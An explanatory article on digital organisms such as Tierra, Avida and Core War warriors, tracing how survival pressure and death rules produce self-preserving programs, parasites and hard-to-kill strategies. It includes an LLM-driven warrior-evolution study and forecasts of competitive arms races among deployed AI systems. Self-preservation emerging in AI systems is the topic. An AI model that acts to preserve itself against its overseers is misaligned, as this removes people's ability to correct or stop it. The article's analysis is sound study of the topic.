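# Digital organisms evolved under survival pressure, and the self-preservation they develop

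## How can a computer program live, die and evolve?

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with heritable errors and competes with other programs for computing resources, chiefly memory and processor time. Researchers have kept populations of them since the early 1990s, mostly to study evolution where they can record every birth, death and mutation. The two best-known systems are Tierra, by the biologist Thomas Ray, and Avida, which Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Christoph Adami developed in 1993, inspired by Tierra. The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself and pass changes on to its copies. In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014), the artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor counts that design as the first attempt at evolution in a digital framework, though von Neumann died in 1957 without running it.

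These programs also die, because memory is limited and experimenters write rules that delete some programs to make room for others. Populations under those rules have evolved ways of staying in existence that nobody wrote into them. Whether this counts as self-preservation depends on what the programs do and which of the term's several meanings we use.

### A program that copies itself

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, each holding a small number. A program is a stretch of cells whose numbers the processor treats as instructions. The processor keeps an instruction pointer, the address of the next cell to run. It reads the number there, carries out the instruction that number stands for, and moves the pointer on by one, unless the instruction was a jump to another address. In a simple machine, nothing marks a cell as "program" or "data", so the processor can run a cell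 as an instruction and later read it as a plain number, which a program needs in order to copy itself.

Ray started Tierra with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, which he calls the ancestor. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes how it reproduces:

1. It searches the nearby memory for a pattern of marker instructions that shows where it begins, then for another that shows where it ends.
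2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its own length.
3. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
4. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time, counting down until nothing is left to copy.
5. It executes a "divide" instruction. The new copy gets an instruction pointer of its own, and the parent loses the right to write in the copy's memory.

The parent then requests another block and copies itself again, in an endless loop. Its first replication takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813, because it measures itself only the first time.

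A program in Tierra is alive while it has a block of memory that no other program may overwrite and a simulated processor that gets a regular turn. Tierra's operating system kills a program by taking away both. The dead program's instructions stay in place until something else overwrites them.

A computer that can carry out any computation may still be unable to host self-copying programs. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by one fixed local rule. They construct an automaton that can perform any computation but cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication, because its computing elements halt whenever they meet one another or cross one another's tracks. To host self-copying programs, a world has to let information pass from one part to another as well as let programs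 compute.

### How an error becomes heritable

Perfect copying would fill the memory with identical programs, and nothing would evolve. Tierra therefore flips bits at random during copying, generally about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. For an 80-instruction program, that is one error in every 12 to 31 offspring. Avida's rate is higher. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used 0.0025 errors per instruction copied, plus occasional insertions and deletions, which gives their 50-instruction ancestor an average of 0.225 mutations per copy.

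The error lasts because no master copy exists to correct it. When the offspring reproduces in its turn, it copies whatever instructions sit in its own cells, the altered one included. Von Neumann had seen the general form of this before anyone knew the structure of DNA. His machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as raw text to copy into the offspring. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, writes out the consequence. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the parts that build, copy and control, let $D$ be any further part, and let $\phi(\ldots)$ be the written description. If an error turns the description of $D$ into that of a different part $D'$, the result of reproduction is

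$$A+B+C+D'+\phi(A+B+C+D')$$

The offspring has the new part and the altered description, so its own offspring will have the new part too. If only the parent's $D$ were damaged and the description stayed intact, the offspring would not inherit the damage. In Tierra, a single string of instructions both does the work and serves as the text to copy.

Ray points out that almost none of the possible programs in ordinary machine code work, so a random change almost always breaks something. He gave Tierra only 32 instructions, exactly as many as five bits can encode, so that flipping a bit always produces a legal instruction. Lenski and colleagues report that most mutations in Avida are harmful or neutral, but a small fraction raise fitness, and selection favors those.

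### The conditions for selection

Selection is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of its requirements in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin stressed that these principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance or require living things. He cited test-tube experiments in which bare RNA molecules, supplied with a copying enzyme, evolved resistance to a chemical that slows their copying. With the chemical, the resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1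 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so resistance was an advantage only in the presence of the chemical.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that the trait under selection must be heritable, but fitness itself need not be. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has.

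Software can meet all three conditions for evolution. Bit flips create variation, and copying a program instruction by instruction provides heredity. Programs also reproduce at different rates, because one version may need fewer steps than another to copy itself and so makes more copies in the same processor time. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) argue that such systems are real instances of evolution, not just simulations of it.

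Speed alone can decide the outcome. Lewontin's own example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Nothing is scarce, yet the strain that divides faster becomes an ever larger share of the population. Godfrey-Smith works a similar case through. Every individual splits into two, but type A takes one day to do so and type B takes two, so an individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring. To find each type's daily growth factor $\lambda$, one solves

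$$1=\sum_x \lambda^{-x}\,l(x)\,m(x)$$

where $l(x)$ is the chance of reaching the age of $x$ days and $m(x)$ is the number of offspring produced at that age. For A the equation becomes $1 = 2/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 2$. For B it becomes $1 = 2/\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. After ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32.

### Fitness functions and implicit fitness

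Experimenters have two ways to make some variants reproduce more than others. One is to write a fitness function, an explicit score that determines which variants the system copies. Lehman and colleagues give the example of evolving a gait for a legged robot. The researcher measures how far each robot walks before it falls, and the software breeds from the controllers whose robots went farthest. Engineers mostly work this way, often using a genetic algorithm, which evolves strings of bits that encode candidate solutions to a problem. Ray (1997), in *Genetic Algorithms*, insists that this is artificial selection, whatever its users call it. The strings do not copy themselves, since the surrounding software scores and copies them.

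The alternative, called implicit fitness, is to assign no score and count whatever persists and multiplies as successful. In *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*, Bedau and Seymour (1995) put evolving agents in a two-dimensional world with a resource that is replenished from time to time. Agents that find enough of it survive and reproduce.

Implicit fitness has no fixed target. *Creativity in Evolution* notes that an individual's fitness then depends on the others around it and changes as they are born and die, so a program that did well in one population may do badly among its own improved descendants. Ray valued the method because he expected free-living programs to exploit one another in ways no designer would have thought to reward, and in Tierra they did.

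Even when fitness is implicit, an experimenter decides how to share out the processor. If every program in Tierra gets the same number of steps per turn, small programs win because they finish a copy in fewer turns, but large programs win if the allowance grows more than in proportion to length. Avida falls between implicit and explicit fitness. Its organisms copy themselves and nobody ranks them, but in the experiments of Lenski and colleagues, performing certain logical operations multiplied an organism's processor speed, by 2 for the easiest and 32 for the hardest. Taylor, in a chapter on virtual worlds, says the researchers engineered the resulting drive towards complexity into the environment.

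### Why a finite memory needs a rule of death

In most of Ray's experiments, the organisms lived in a shared block of memory, called the "soup", that held about 60,000 instructions. By the time the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, a single ancestor and its descendants filled 80 per cent of the soup, with about 375 adults and their half-finished offspring. Without deaths, the population would then fill the remaining space and no new programs could be born, so evolution would stop.

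The experimenter therefore has to choose which programs die. Tierra's operating system includes a "reaper", which generally kills the oldest programs first but moves error-prone ones forward in the queue. In Lenski and colleagues' Avida experiments, the organisms occupied a grid of 3,600 cells. Each newborn went at random into its parent's cell or one of the eight adjacent cells, killing any organism already there, regardless of its age or errors.

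The same trait can have different value in Tierra and Avida. A mutation that helps a Tierran program avoid errors can directly lengthen its life, because the reaper removes it later. In Avida, the same mutation can spread only by helping the organism copy itself faster. Even rules that look like housekeeping therefore shape selection. If a rule tests for some property before killing a program, any heritable difference that helps programs pass the test will tend to spread.

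Killing alone does not produce adaptation. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease removes one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. The proportions change, and he is inclined to call this a part of natural selection that is not enough on its own. A death rule can change how common existing variants are, but new variants come from errors in reproduction. A population builds up a complicated adaptation by repeating both steps many times.

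Tierra also flips bits at random across the whole soup, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. Ray compares these flips to cosmic rays. They eventually disable any program that stays in one place, even if the reaper never reaches it.

### Three meanings of self-preservation

People who write about survival in machines often confuse three things: an individual that lasts a long time, a lineage that persists, and an agent that has a goal of continuing to exist.

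A long-lasting individual is a single program that keeps running in the same block of memory. A lineage is an organism together with its ancestors and descendants, and it can persist even if every individual in it is short-lived. Lenski and colleagues traced one lineage from the original program to the most common program at the end of a run. It passed through many thousands of generations, and in 344 of them the offspring differed genetically from its parent. By the end, the early members were long gone, much of their code had changed, and the genome had grown from 50 instructions to 83.

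What is good for the lineage can be bad for the individual. Godfrey-Smith's type A individuals exist for half as long as type B individuals before they split, and type A takes over. Avida's death rule makes the conflict sharper. If the nine possible cells are equally likely, an organism runs a one-in-nine risk of being overwritten by its own offspring every time it reproduces. One that stopped reproducing would on average live longer, and its line would end with it. (Biologists have a related distinction between replicators, the things that get copied, and vehicles, the individuals that carry them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* sets out.)

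Self-preserving behaviour is behaviour that makes an individual or its lineage more likely to persist, whatever its internal workings. Saying that an agent has a self-preservation goal is a much stronger claim, because the agent must represent its own continuation internally and use that representation to guide its choices. Ray's ancestor represents itself in a sense, since it keeps its own address and length in its registers, the processor's small working stores. But it uses those numbers only to copy the right stretch of memory. Nothing in its 80 instructions represents its future, and it never compares an outcome in which it survives with one in which it does not.

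Nearly all the evidence from digital organisms concerns individuals that last and lineages that persist. A population can become very hard to kill without any member having a goal, since evolution, as Lehman and colleagues put it, lacks foresight and intentionality. This does not rule out evolution producing an agent with the goal of surviving, but survival alone is poor evidence of that goal. A claim about goals needs evidence about what happens inside the agent.

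### Selection and learning

Selection also differs from learning, though both can produce something well suited to its surroundings. Learning changes an individual during its life, whereas selection changes the make-up of a population across generations, even if no individual adjusts its behaviour. The Tierran ancestor cannot learn and runs the same loop until it dies. If its descendants become better at avoiding the reaper, it is because those that were worse at it left fewer copies.

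Evolution and learning can occur together. In Polyworld, a simulated world that Larry Yaeger built in the 1990s, each agent's genes determine the neural network that controls it, but the agent can also learn in simple ways as it moves about, eats, fights and mates. If an agent avoids a dangerous neighbour, an observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether it was born with the tendency or learned it. The observer would have to examine the agent's network at birth, or raise a genetically identical agent where there was no danger.

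Learning can also pass from one lifetime to the next. For inheritance, Lewontin's principles require only that offspring resemble their parents, and he names cultural inheritance as one way this can happen. If an individual learns something and its successors receive a copy, what it learned is heritable, and selection can act on it as it does on a gene.

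## What did Core War and computer viruses show about code that copies itself?

Programmers were writing code that copied itself and competed for memory about thirty years before Tierra. They made almost every improvement by hand, so these programs show how far self-copying code gets when people have to make the changes.

### Darwin and Creeper

V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories invented a game called Darwin in August 1961, and his colleague M. D. McIlroy wrote the umpire program that night. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) preserves the original rules. Each player wrote a species of program, and copies of every species started at random places in a shared stretch of memory, usually 10,000 cells long. The program in control could probe an address to find out what was there, kill the occupant, or claim free space for a new copy of itself.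 Each species had 20 protected cells, and a program that probed one lost control to the program it had probed. The player whose species outlasted the others won.

Another colleague, R. Morris, ended the game a couple of weeks later with a program of 44 cells. When it found the edge of another program, it probed a small distance further in. If that worked, it used the same distance on the next program it attacked. If it hit a protected cell, it changed the distance the next time it had control. Each new copy started with a distance that had already worked, so the program passed on what it had learned during its life. But new designs came only from the players, who had to show one another their programs after each game and could then revise them.

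In 1971, Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson explains that it demonstrated a system for shifting programs to less busy machines, though Creeper itself moved "because it could, not because it was advantageous to do so". Tomlinson altered it so that it sometimes copied itself instead of moving, then wrote Reaper, which went from machine to machine terminating copies of Creeper. Tierra's reaper is unrelated. Creeper could have reached at most 28 machines, whose operators had agreed to the experiment, and Tomlinson recalls no unintended problems.

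A. K. Dewdney, a columnist at *Scientific American*, got the idea for Core War from a garbled version of this story and introduced the game to readers in May 1984.

### How Core War works

Core War takes place in a ring of simulated memory, usually 8,000 cells long, so the cell after the last one is the first. Players write programs, called warriors, in a small language called Redcode, in which each instruction fills one cell. The most important instruction is `MOV A B`, which copies the contents of the cell A places ahead into the cell B places ahead. A negative number points backwards.

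The simulator puts two warriors at random positions in memory and runs one instruction from each in turn. Either warrior can read, overwrite or run any cell. Some cells hold plain data, such as a zero, which the simulator cannot run. Execution stops when it reaches one of these cells, and a warrior with nothing left running loses. If both are still running at the time limit, the battle is a draw. A simple attack is to scatter zeros through memory until one lands in the enemy's code.

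Dewdney's *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats* (March 1985) added an instruction called `SPL`, which splits a warrior's execution into two streams. Dewdney considered letting every stream run once per cycle, but thought this would reward unlimited proliferation and leave little role for intelligence. He instead made a warrior's streams share its turns, so a warrior with 1,000 streams runs each of them a thousandth as often, though the enemy must still stop all of them to win.

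The shortest warrior, the imp, is a single instruction, `MOV 0 1`. If it starts in cell 100, the simulator copies it into cell 101. Execution then moves to cell 101, which now holds `MOV 0 1`, and the copying repeats. The imp travels round the ring one cell per turn and leaves a trail of copies.

Dewdney's *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* describes what happens when an imp runs through another warrior. Sooner or later the other warrior jumps back to a part of its code that the imp has overwritten, finds `MOV 0 1` there and becomes a second imp, following the first. It now runs the enemy's code but has not lost, because a warrior stays in the game as long as any of its streams of execution is running, even if its own instructions have been overwritten.

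MICE, a replicating warrior by Chip Wendell, won the first international tournament from a field of 31. It has eight instructions and works as follows:

1. A two-instruction loop copies MICE one cell at a time, last instruction first, to a place about 833 cells away.
2. A counter drops by one for each cell copied, and the loop ends when the counter reaches zero.
3. A split instruction starts a stream of execution in the new copy.
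4. The parent goes back to the beginning and makes another copy, while its offspring does the same.

In the final round, MICE met CHANG1, which scattered zeros and produced imps. The zeros killed many copies of MICE, but MICE kept making more, and some of them overwrote imps. All four battles ended in draws. MICE took the title because it beat Wendell's other finalist, MIDGET, which had also drawn with CHANG1. Rapid copying made MICE hard to eliminate, but it was not enough to defeat CHANG1, its strongest opponent.

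Each copy of MICE also checks whether its first cell still holds a zero. If something has overwritten that cell, the copy runs into a data cell and stops. Without this check, a captured copy could carry on as an imp and use up turns that the other copies share. Wendell wrote the check into the program, though it looks like a trait that selection might favour, because stopping one copy helps the rest of the population.

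### Are computer viruses alive?

A computer virus is code that attaches copies of itself to other programs and runs when they run. A worm is an independent program that travels between machines. Both spread outside any game, in memory that their authors do not control.

A harmless program can spread in much the same way. In his 1985 column, Dewdney describes Animal, a guessing game that a programmer altered so that each play copied it into another user's directory. Copies eventually filled every directory in the company and began to clog the disks. Someone then released a version that copied itself twice per play, overwrote the old one wherever it landed, and was set to delete itself after a year. The new version displaced the original because it multiplied faster, and after a year every copy of it deleted itself.

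Around 1990, researchers began to ask seriously whether such code is alive. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, listed eight properties they associate with life and checked whether a computer virus has them. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, applied the same eight properties to viruses and added growth. He had published an earlier version of his argument, *Computer Viruses* (1991), in the same volume as Ray's first long paper on Tierra.

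| Property | Farmer and Belin | Spafford |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time, not a particular object | Met | Nearly met, if computer memory counts as space |
| Self-reproduction | Met | Apparently met, but the computer does the copying |
| A stored description of itself | Met | Met, and the clearest match |
| A metabolism | Met, using the host computer's | Not met, since the computer uses the energy |
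| Functional interaction with its surroundings | Met | Met |
| Parts that depend on one another | Met, since erasing an instruction can kill it | Met, but a dismantled virus works again once reassembled |
| Stability under disturbance | Partly met: small electrical noise does no harm, large disturbances do | Met, on many machines and configurations |
| Ability to evolve | Met only through human programmers | Not met |
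| Growth | Left off the list, because crystals and rubbish dumps grow too | Met, with infected systems roughly doubling each year |

Farmer and Belin treat life as a matter of degree and conclude that computer viruses are not fully alive. Spafford concludes that viruses are not alive at all, and that refining them could not make them alive unless we drastically changed what we mean by "life".

They mostly agree on the facts. Spafford denies that a virus has a metabolism because the computer would use the same amount of energy running a game. But his argument leaves out the scarcity of processor time. Ray treats processor time as the digital counterpart of energy, and a program that gets more of it can make more copies even if the computer uses no more electricity. Farmer and Belin also point out that biological viruses rely on the metabolism of their hosts.

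Spafford's objection about copying has a similar problem, because selection can act on things that need outside machinery to copy them. He compares a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier, which do nothing themselves, though someone can follow them to build a machine that copies them. The RNA molecules in Lewontin's example also needed outside help, since the experimenters supplied the enzyme, yet they evolved resistance. Relying on outside machinery may still count against calling something an organism.

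The two papers largely agree on evolution. Random changes to a virus almost always break it, and the successful variants come from people who edit the code, often to get past antivirus software. Some viruses change their appearance from copy to copy, but Spafford observes that their function stays the same and that a programmer designed how they change. He also mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that combined into forms unlike either parent, though these usually could not spread further.

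He doubts that anyone could build a virus that evolves, because he thinks it would have to be far larger than the programs it infects. Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor is evidence against that reason. It has no code to mutate itself, because the simulated computer introduces the errors. An ordinary computer doesn't mutate a virus this way, and most errors in the virus's code would be fatal anyway.

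*Viruses Are Good for You*, an essay on the same comparison, argues that computer viruses differ essentially from organic life because they are products of culture rather than nature. That accurately describes where their variation comes from, but it doesn't rule out evolution in virus populations, since Lewontin's principles allow cultural inheritance. Programmers create variants, antivirus software removes some more readily than others, and the survivors are copied and edited again. Farmer and Belin note that the structure of known viruses places them in a family tree with well-defined lineages. The virus and its programmers together form an evolving system, even if the virus alone does not.

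### Ray's objection

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, would call a system living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning that it keeps producing new structures and processes that its creator did not design or foresee. Core War programs, viruses and worms replicate but, he writes, "fortunately" do not evolve, so he thinks they are unlikely ever to become fully living. "Fortunately" reflects his concern that evolving code could get loose on real machines, which is one reason he ran Tierra on a simulated one.

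Ray requires self-replication because without it the experimenter has to decide in advance what to select for, as with a genetic algorithm. He doubts that Core War programs can evolve because random changes easily break ordinary machine code, a weakness he calls brittleness. Redcode appears to have about ten instructions, but most of them contain one or two addresses, each with its own number and mode of use, and a mutation can change any of these. Ray counts every combination as a separate instruction, which gives Redcode about $10^{11}$ instructions, compared with Tierra's 32.

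Changing one number can break the imp, whose only instruction is `MOV 0 1`. If the instruction becomes `MOV 0 2`, it copies itself two cells ahead, but execution still moves only one cell ahead, where in an empty memory it meets a data cell and stops. Only one of the 8,000 possible values for the last number makes an imp.

Frederick Stahl had run into similar trouble in an earlier experiment, which he described in a letter quoted in Dewdney's 1985 column. He had built a miniature world on an IBM 650, a computer with drum memory. His creatures crawled through memory eating non-zero numbers, and once they had eaten enough, they copied themselves with occasional random errors. Stahl gave up after a run in which a sterile mutant killed and ate the only fertile creature. His world had replication, inheritance, mutation and death, but its population was too small to survive one bad mutation. He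 concluded that interesting results would need far more memory and much longer runs.

Farmer and Belin take brittleness as seriously as Ray, who quotes them as saying that overcoming it is probably the central problem of artificial life. They are more hopeful about the outcome, and expect that someone will eventually create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve. They also describe VENUS, a modified Core War by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues in which programs mutate and need a steadily replenished resource to run. When the resource was plentiful, simple organisms that copied themselves and split appeared from partly random starting conditions. This counts against the idea that a Core War world must be barren, but it falls well short of Ray's standard, because the organisms were primitive and their appearance doesn't show that they kept evolving.

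### Digital Red Queen

Researchers have also evolved Core War warriors with random mutations and explicit scores, but most of these methods worked only in small memories. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random mutations with changes written by a large language model. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that organisms must constantly adapt just to keep up with others that are also adapting.

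A run starts with one warrior. In the first round, the system searches for a second warrior that beats it. In each later round, it searches for a warrior that does well against the unchanged champions of earlier rounds when they all run in the same memory at once.

Within a round, the software keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how many streams of execution they start and how much of the memory they use. Each square holds the best warrior of its type found so far. The software picks one, gives its code and a short Redcode manual to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asks for a change that might improve performance. It then tests the new version in 20 battles from random starting positions. If the new version scores higher than the warrior in the square for its type, it replaces that warrior. The grid preserves unusual designs that may later lead to better ones, and when the researchers reduced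 it to a single square, the search produced weaker warriors.

The score rewards staying alive and outliving others. In a battle of $T$ time steps between $N$ warriors, let $n_t$ be the number still running at step $t$. A warrior whose last running step is $s$ then scores

$$\frac{N}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n_s}\right)$$

If two warriors both last to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

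Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 fixed, human-made opponents, with 1,000 attempts per opponent. A warrior that the model wrote without any search beat only 1.7 per cent of the human warriors on average, and picking the best of eight such warriors for each opponent raised this to 22.1 per cent. After evolution, 96.3 per cent of the human warriors lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior, though the gap between 22.1 and 96.3 per cent partly reflects the use of 1,000 attempts rather than eight. A typical evolved warrior could beat or draw with only 27.9 per cent of the human warriors, so most were specialists that did badly against opponents they had not met.

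They then carried out 96 runs, each starting from a different human-made warrior. The runs produced 1,920 grids, or 20 rounds per run. The researchers measured robustness by testing the champions one-on-one against 317 human-made warriors that had not been used in the search. The average share that a champion could beat or draw with rose over the rounds, whether it had evolved against only the previous champion or a longer history of champions. One of the strongest warriors they describe beats 80.13 per cent of the human-made warriors and beats or draws with 84.54 per cent. Because it is a selected example, it is weak evidence of how the typical champion performs.

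Testing new warriors against up to ten past champions, rather than only the latest, also led to 77 per cent fewer circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A population that isn't tested against old opponents can keep changing and still lose to a strategy it has beaten before.

The 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues measured by each champion's scores against the 317 human-made warriors. The variation in code between runs stayed about the same, so different programs had arrived at similar ways of surviving, much as eyes evolved separately in insects and mammals. The convergence is weak and appears only in the statistics of many runs. The fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

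On average across all the grids, the best warriors started many streams of execution and used little of the memory. An opponent has to stop every stream, so having many makes a warrior hard to kill, as it did for MICE. This time a search for high survival scores found the strategy. The behaviour is self-preserving, but a warrior doesn't need to represent its own survival to behave this way.

### Does a language model supply what Ray found missing?

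A language model helps with brittleness because it can change an address together with the instructions that depend on it, whereas a random mutation changes one number and leaves the rest of the program as it was. Kumar and colleagues say their method could use random mutation, but that some prior knowledge of which programs work is crucial when most changes produce broken code. They report no run with random mutation, so their results do not show how much the model contributed.

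The method does not meet Ray's requirement of self-replication. A warrior may copy itself many times during a battle, but none of those copies enters the next round. The surrounding software selects which code to keep, and the model writes the next version. In Ray's terms this is artificial selection, with a fitness function that measures survival. The results also do not show open-ended evolution. Behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds, which the researchers partly expected because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. Twenty rounds are too few to tell whether new behaviour would stop appearing.

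The language model changes warriors as human authors changed viruses, so Spafford could make the same complaint about it, that every change comes from outside the program. That complaint matters for deciding whether a warrior is alive, but much less for deciding whether selection can make a population of programs harder to kill, because selection works on heritable differences wherever they come from. The cycle of revision no longer has to wait, as it did in 1961, for a player to study the last game.

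The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 440* (2026), goes further and expects competition to cause sustained, broad evolution of AI systems and the software around them. Kumar and colleagues also think deployed language models will probably enter similar arms races as they interact. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the programs that evolved were at most 100 instructions long and could run only inside the simulator, and the language model that rewrote them did not change.

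## What evolved in Tierra when old and faulty programs were killed?

Ray was a tropical ecologist with no formal training in computer science. According to *TIERRA*, a Stanford University web page, an MIT hacker introduced him to self-copying code through Core War. Tierra's programs share memory and take turns running, as in Core War, but they cannot overwrite one another.

### Blocks, templates and time slices

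An organism in Tierra can write only to its own block of memory and the block it is filling with its offspring, but it can read and run any other organism's code. Ray compares this to a semi-permeable cell membrane.

Organisms find code by matching patterns. In ordinary machine code, a jump specifies the exact address of its target. In Tierra, a jump is followed by a short pattern built from two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. The processor searches outwards in both directions for the complementary pattern, so a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind wherever their surfaces fit. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions. If it fails, the processor ignores the jump and records an error.

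Of the ancestor's 80 instructions, 48 serve only as parts of these patterns, or templates. The template 1111 marks the ancestor's beginning, 1110 marks its end, and 1100 marks the start of its copy procedure, which copies it one instruction at a time. Searches can extend beyond an organism's own block, so if the organism lacks the template it needs, the processor may find it in a neighbour and run the neighbour's code.

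The slicer, the part of the operating system that shares out processor time, gives the organisms turns in a circular queue. A newborn enters just ahead of its mother, so every other organism gets a turn before the newborn's first. The experimenter can make the number of instructions in a turn proportional to $L^p$, where $L$ is the organism's length. If an organism executes $c$ instructions for each one it copies, a complete copy costs $cL$, and the number of copies it finishes per turn is proportional to

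$$\frac{L^p}{cL}=\frac{L^{p-1}}{c}$$

Equal turns ($p=0$) therefore favour short organisms, and any $p$ above 1 favours long ones. With $p=1$, length cancels out and only the processor time per copied instruction matters.

Besides random bit flips, Tierra has a third source of error: the processor occasionally carries out an instruction slightly wrongly, so that an instruction meant to add one to a number adds two or nothing. Ray found that once parasites have appeared, evolution can continue without any of these errors, because parasites copy inaccurately and move pieces of code between organisms. He had not worked out how, but suspected that parasites fail to distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code.

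### The reaper queue

A separate queue determines who dies. It works as follows:

1. The reaper starts killing when organisms fill a set share of the memory, such as 80 per cent.
2. Each newborn enters at the bottom of the queue, and the reaper always kills the organism at the top.
3. An organism that executes an instruction with an error moves up one place, unless the organism ahead of it has made more errors.
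4. Two of the 32 instructions are hard to execute without an error. An organism that executes one of them successfully moves down one place, unless it has made more errors than the organism below it.

Even an organism that makes no errors tends to rise in the queue, because organisms above it die and newborns join below. Errors speed up the rise, and success with the two hard instructions slows it down. An organism's copying speed does not directly affect its position.

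Killing old and faulty programs does give every organism a short life. *Tierra.doc*, the program's manual (Ray 1998), prints the log of a run that started from the same 80-instruction ancestor. During the second million executed instructions, the population averaged 374 adults, with 880 births and 881 deaths, or about 1,135 executed instructions per death. The ancestor needs 839 instructions to make its first copy and 1,652 to make two, so a typical organism had time to finish one copy but not a second. This fits Ray's observation that organisms in a newly filled soup generally reproduce once and die.

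In any population of constant size, individuals leave one offspring each on average, whatever kills them. Tierra kills organisms roughly in order of age, so most live for about the same time and it is hard for one to gain an advantage by outliving the rest. But an organism that copies itself in half the usual time can leave two offspring while its neighbours leave one.

Later versions relaxed the strict order. In a typical settings file from the 1998 manual, one setting makes the reaper kill the oldest organism within range of where a newborn needs memory, and another lets it choose from the top 30 per cent of the queue.

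### Parasites and resistant hosts

The first parasites usually appeared within a few million executed instructions. Ray shows how a single flipped bit can produce one:

1. The flip changes instruction 42 of the ancestor from 0 to 1, so the template at the start of the copy procedure becomes 1110 instead of 1100.
2. The template 1110 also marks the organism's end. When the mutant measures itself, it finds this false end first and calculates a length of 45.
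3. It requests a block of 45 instructions and copies only the first 45 of its own into it. The offspring therefore has no copy procedure.
4. When the offspring tries to run its copy procedure, the search continues into neighbouring memory. If an ancestor lies within range, the offspring's processor runs the ancestor's copy procedure.
5. The offspring's processor still holds the offspring's own address and length, so the borrowed code copies the offspring.

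A debugger display in the manual shows a parasite doing this. Its block begins at address 12,595, but its instruction pointer is at 12,572, 23 addresses before the block.

The parasite uses its own processor time and does not alter the host. In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in a University of Delaware magazine, Ray compares the parasite to someone reading a newspaper over your shoulder. The host suffers only because the parasite competes with it for space and time. This competition is severe when programs get equal turns on the processor, because the parasite has only 45 instructions to copy and the host has 80.

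Some hosts that were 79 instructions long could resist these parasites. In one test, Ray placed a parasite between two resistant hosts of the same type. The parasite reproduced a little at first and then quickly died out, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the original ancestor. Hosts of this length also dominated freely evolving soups for long periods, while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

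Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame the host's resistance. Ray tested one that descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven new instructions replacing one old one, and found that it could coexist with the resistant host. He also tried 14 other parasites of the same length and none could invade, so the first one succeeded because of its particular code and not its size.

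### Hyper-parasites, neighbours and cheaters

A hyper-parasite exploits parasites. The example that Ray analysed has 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's, and can reproduce alone. When a parasite's processor enters the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure ends by jumping into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop, whereas the ancestor's would return control to the parasite. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy, which replaces the parasite's address and length in the processor's registers with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

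The ancestor measures itself in only 26 executed instructions, so repeating the step probably takes little computation compared with what a second processor provides. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction in these communities by taking over the processor time that the parasites needed to reproduce. They did not attack the parasites' code or move them up the reaper queue.

With the parasites gone, most organisms had close relatives for neighbours. Social organisms 61 instructions long then evolved that could reproduce only in groups. In one of them, the jump back to the start of the self-measuring code searches for a template at the organism's end instead of its beginning. The program fails unless a similar organism lies just before it in memory. If one does, the processor lands at the end of that neighbour, runs past it and enters the first organism at its beginning.

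Ray thinks this dependence was an advantage because it allowed a shorter genome. The social organisms were 24 per cent smaller than the ancestor, partly because they used templates of three instructions instead of four. Three instructions give only eight possible templates, and catching one another's jumps helped the organisms manage with so few.

The manual describes a second kind of social organism, also 61 instructions long. It searches for a template that forms only where the tail of one organism touches the head of the next. Only the first kind can tolerate a gap between neighbours, so Ray was not surprised that it prevailed.

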